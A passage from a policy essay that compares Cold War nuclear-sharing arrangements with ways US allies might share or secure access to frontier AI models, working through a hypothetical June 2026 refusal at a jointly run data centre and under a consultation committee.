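The United States government owned the missiles and warheads that Kennedy offered. Today it can forbid a company from supplying a model, as it did in June, but to give allies a share in one it would have to buy the share, pass a law or persuade the owners.

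Congress solved a similar problem for satellites by creating a company, COMSAT, through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. COMSAT sold half its shares to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT then managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years. Doing this for AI would be harder because Congress would be dealing with established companies whose shareholders expect to keep the profits.

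*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that letting people and governments around the world invest in AI companies would be more practical than a project modelled on the Manhattan Project or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Such investment could give allies income quickly, but it would not have protected them in June, when a German shareholder in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

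Private ownership also means that either the US government or the company could refuse an ally, whereas West Germany had to worry only about the president refusing. Anthropic had already turned down some military uses that its own government wanted, and could presumably turn down an allied government too.

Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful for thinking about how few people control a dangerous technology. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that many people have similar worries about AI executives. A joint project would require more people to agree before a release. Supporters of the Multilateral Force mostly argued that sharing would restrain Germany,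 but sharing could also restrain the owner.

### A good-enough model is within reach

A West German bomb would have been slow to build and hard to hide. An ally that wants its own AI can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and adapt it to its own needs legally and without alarming anyone. The best of these models are probably only months behind the leading American ones.

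Fear of isolation restrained West Germany in the 1960s, but that fear would be weaker in the case of AI. An American president probably wouldn't withdraw troops because Germany had adapted an open-weight model for its ministries. A shared project therefore could not keep allies from having their own AI. At most, it could persuade them that competing at the frontier was a waste of money.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, think Europe should aim for "AI latency". They take the idea from countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium and industry to build them fairly quickly. Under their plan, a group of European countries would learn to adapt open-weight models, build up shared data and computing power, and practise switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what kind of disruption would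 make them start building a full-scale model. This would cost much less than an independent European digital industry, for which Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate of $300 billion over a decade.

The NPT let West Germany keep an option in its civil nuclear industry similar to the one allies have if they can adapt and train their own AI models. If Washington demanded that allies give up that ability in return for a share in a frontier model, it would be demanding more than the treaty required of West Germany, and it could still switch the model off.

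Frontier models are harder to build in secret. Belfield points out that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The largest training runs also need data centres that nobody could hide. So the critics' objection about detection is much stronger for a good-enough model than for a frontier one.

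Belfield concedes that his argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that the techniques for this have improved rapidly since 2023, though nobody has yet shown the newest ones working at the scale of the largest models. They see distributed training as a way for European countries to pool their computing power, which is about a tenth of America's. It would make a joint project without the United States easier and training runs harder to spot.

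Frontier AI keeps improving, which creates a difficulty that nuclear negotiators did not have. A bomb from 1965 would still destroy a city, so a state that renounced nuclear weapons knew what it was giving up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) agrees with critics that preventing the spread of dangerous AI will be very hard while the best models keep improving, and the institute wants governments to halt that improvement. Without a halt, an ally that closed its frontier laboratories would need the supplier to keep sharing newer models, and returning to the frontier would become more expensive every year. Allies therefore have good reason not to promise to close their laboratories.

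### What Beijing could do about a joint project

Soviet objections helped shape the NPT's ban on handing warheads to a group of allies, though they did not end the plan for the fleet. Moscow had this influence because Washington wanted a treaty. China would have similar influence over a joint AI project only if Washington wanted an agreement with China more than it wanted the project.

The United States could give up a shared AI project to reach an agreement with China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would like the two countries to lead a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. If Washington took up the idea, it would probably have to abandon a project meant to build better models with its allies. Even Forethought's plan for a project led by democracies leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chip-making, to improve the chance that China would join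 later.

Hatz's review gives some reasons to doubt that an agreement on AI is close. It cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The critics are therefore right that disagreement about the risks of AI weakens the analogy with the 1960s, when everyone at Geneva knew what a warhead could do.

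The Soviet Union was never going to offer West Germany a bomb, but Chinese companies already publish AI models that European businesses use. If the United States refused its partners too often, some could switch to a Chinese model without anyone's permission. This gives Washington a reason to be generous, and means a joint project would have to be clearly better than the models Chinese companies give away.

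China could also threaten the site, which, unlike a missile ship, cannot move. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival powers threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure to deter any of them from seizing an overwhelming lead. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 has already produced the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. A country that hosted the joint data centre might be putting a target on its territory, as West Germany did when it accepted American warheads.

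### A June 2026 refusal at a joint data centre

Suppose the seven nations that crewed the *Ricketts* build an AI data centre in Germany for €10 billion, and Germany pays 40 per cent. An American company supplies a frontier model in encrypted form, and each government holds one part of the key. Under the unanimity rule that Kennedy wanted for the fleet, all seven must release their parts every 30 days, or the model stops. On 12 June Washington bars foreigners from using the model, and 18 days later it reverses the decision.

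Washington refuses by holding back its part of the key at the next renewal. If the members last renewed on 1 June, the model runs until the end of the month and nobody in Germany notices the refusal. If the next renewal falls on 13 June, the members lose the model for 17 days. Averaged over all possible renewal dates, the members lose access for 5.4 days, compared with 18 days for a customer who buys access over a network.

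The length of the renewal period matters more here than the size of Germany's stake. With daily renewal, the members would lose an average of 17.5 days, and Germany's €4 billion would have gained it half a day. American officials would probably want daily renewal or an emergency switch, so that a model they considered dangerous could not run for another month. They could also order American staff to stop work.

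The unanimity rule would work much worse for AI than for missiles. One ally's refusal to fire the fleet's missiles would have left them unused, as every member hoped they would be, but one ally's refusal to renew the key would cut off the model for hospitals in six other countries. Suppose each of the seven members has a 2 per cent chance of refusing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is then 13 per cent in a month and 82 per cent in a year. If only the United States had a veto, the chance of a refusal within a year would be 22 per cent.

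Majority voting with an American veto would suit Germany better for a shared data centre than for the fleet, because a German veto over the data centre would mostly let Germany disconnect its own users. But an American refusal would stand whether or not Germany had a veto, and however much Germany had paid.

Germany would be better off after an American refusal than it would have been with the fleet, because a data centre can run another model, while a missile ship without warheads is of little use. If the members had an open-weight model ready and their agreement allowed it, they could switch within days and would lose only the difference in quality. American officials would know this when deciding whether to refuse.

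The old fear that a share would help Germany towards a programme of its own is also better founded for the data centre than for the fleet. Unlike sailors trained on Polaris, engineers who had run a frontier model for several years would know a good deal about adapting one and something about training one, and they would have the chips. The data centre is a better investment for Germany than the fleet, but a worse one for an American government that wants to prevent a rival.

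### The same refusal with a consultation body

Suppose the seven governments build nothing, and Germany keeps its €4 billion. They buy access from American companies and set up a committee modelled on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). On 12 June Washington orders the model shut off. The committee has no power to stop it, so all seven governments lose access for 18 days.

The committee could do better if its members agreed in advance what would happen. Johnson's promise to Kiesinger in 1968 was useful because it covered a specific case, selective nuclear strikes by German forces. A similar promise about AI could name a few organisations that would keep a restricted version of the model while American officials investigated. NATO's cyber defenders and the EU's cybersecurity agency would be obvious candidates, since both had been using Mythos for ten days when the order came.

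If Washington had made such a promise and honoured it, those organisations would have kept access throughout. If it had only added them to the list of trusted American organisations that regained Mythos on 26 June, they would have lost access for about 14 days instead of 18. Washington might also find it easier to trust a few known organisations than everyone with access to a joint data centre. A good consultation agreement could therefore protect the most important users better during short refusals than a 40 per cent share with daily renewal, but it would not help ordinary German companies.

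The committee might avoid an issue when its members needed to discuss it. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* reports that Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, thinks allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The committee might also include the wrong people. Defence ministers sit in the NPG, but the June order came from the Commerce Department, which had not asked other agencies to review it. An AI committee would need a rule requiring Commerce to convene it before acting, or within hours in an emergency. It would also need to include the companies, which know whether they can disconnect some users without disconnecting everyone.

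Consultation in NATO also had stronger backing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains that the United States made its nuclear promise more believable by stationing thousands of Americans on allied territory, where a large Soviet attack would have involved them. The planning group gave allies a voice in a guarantee that already put American lives at risk.

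Nothing comparable backs access to AI. American companies lose sales when Washington cuts off their foreign customers, but that did not prevent the June order. American investment in a European data centre would be a somewhat larger stake, though Washington could still withdraw the model and leave the data centre in place.
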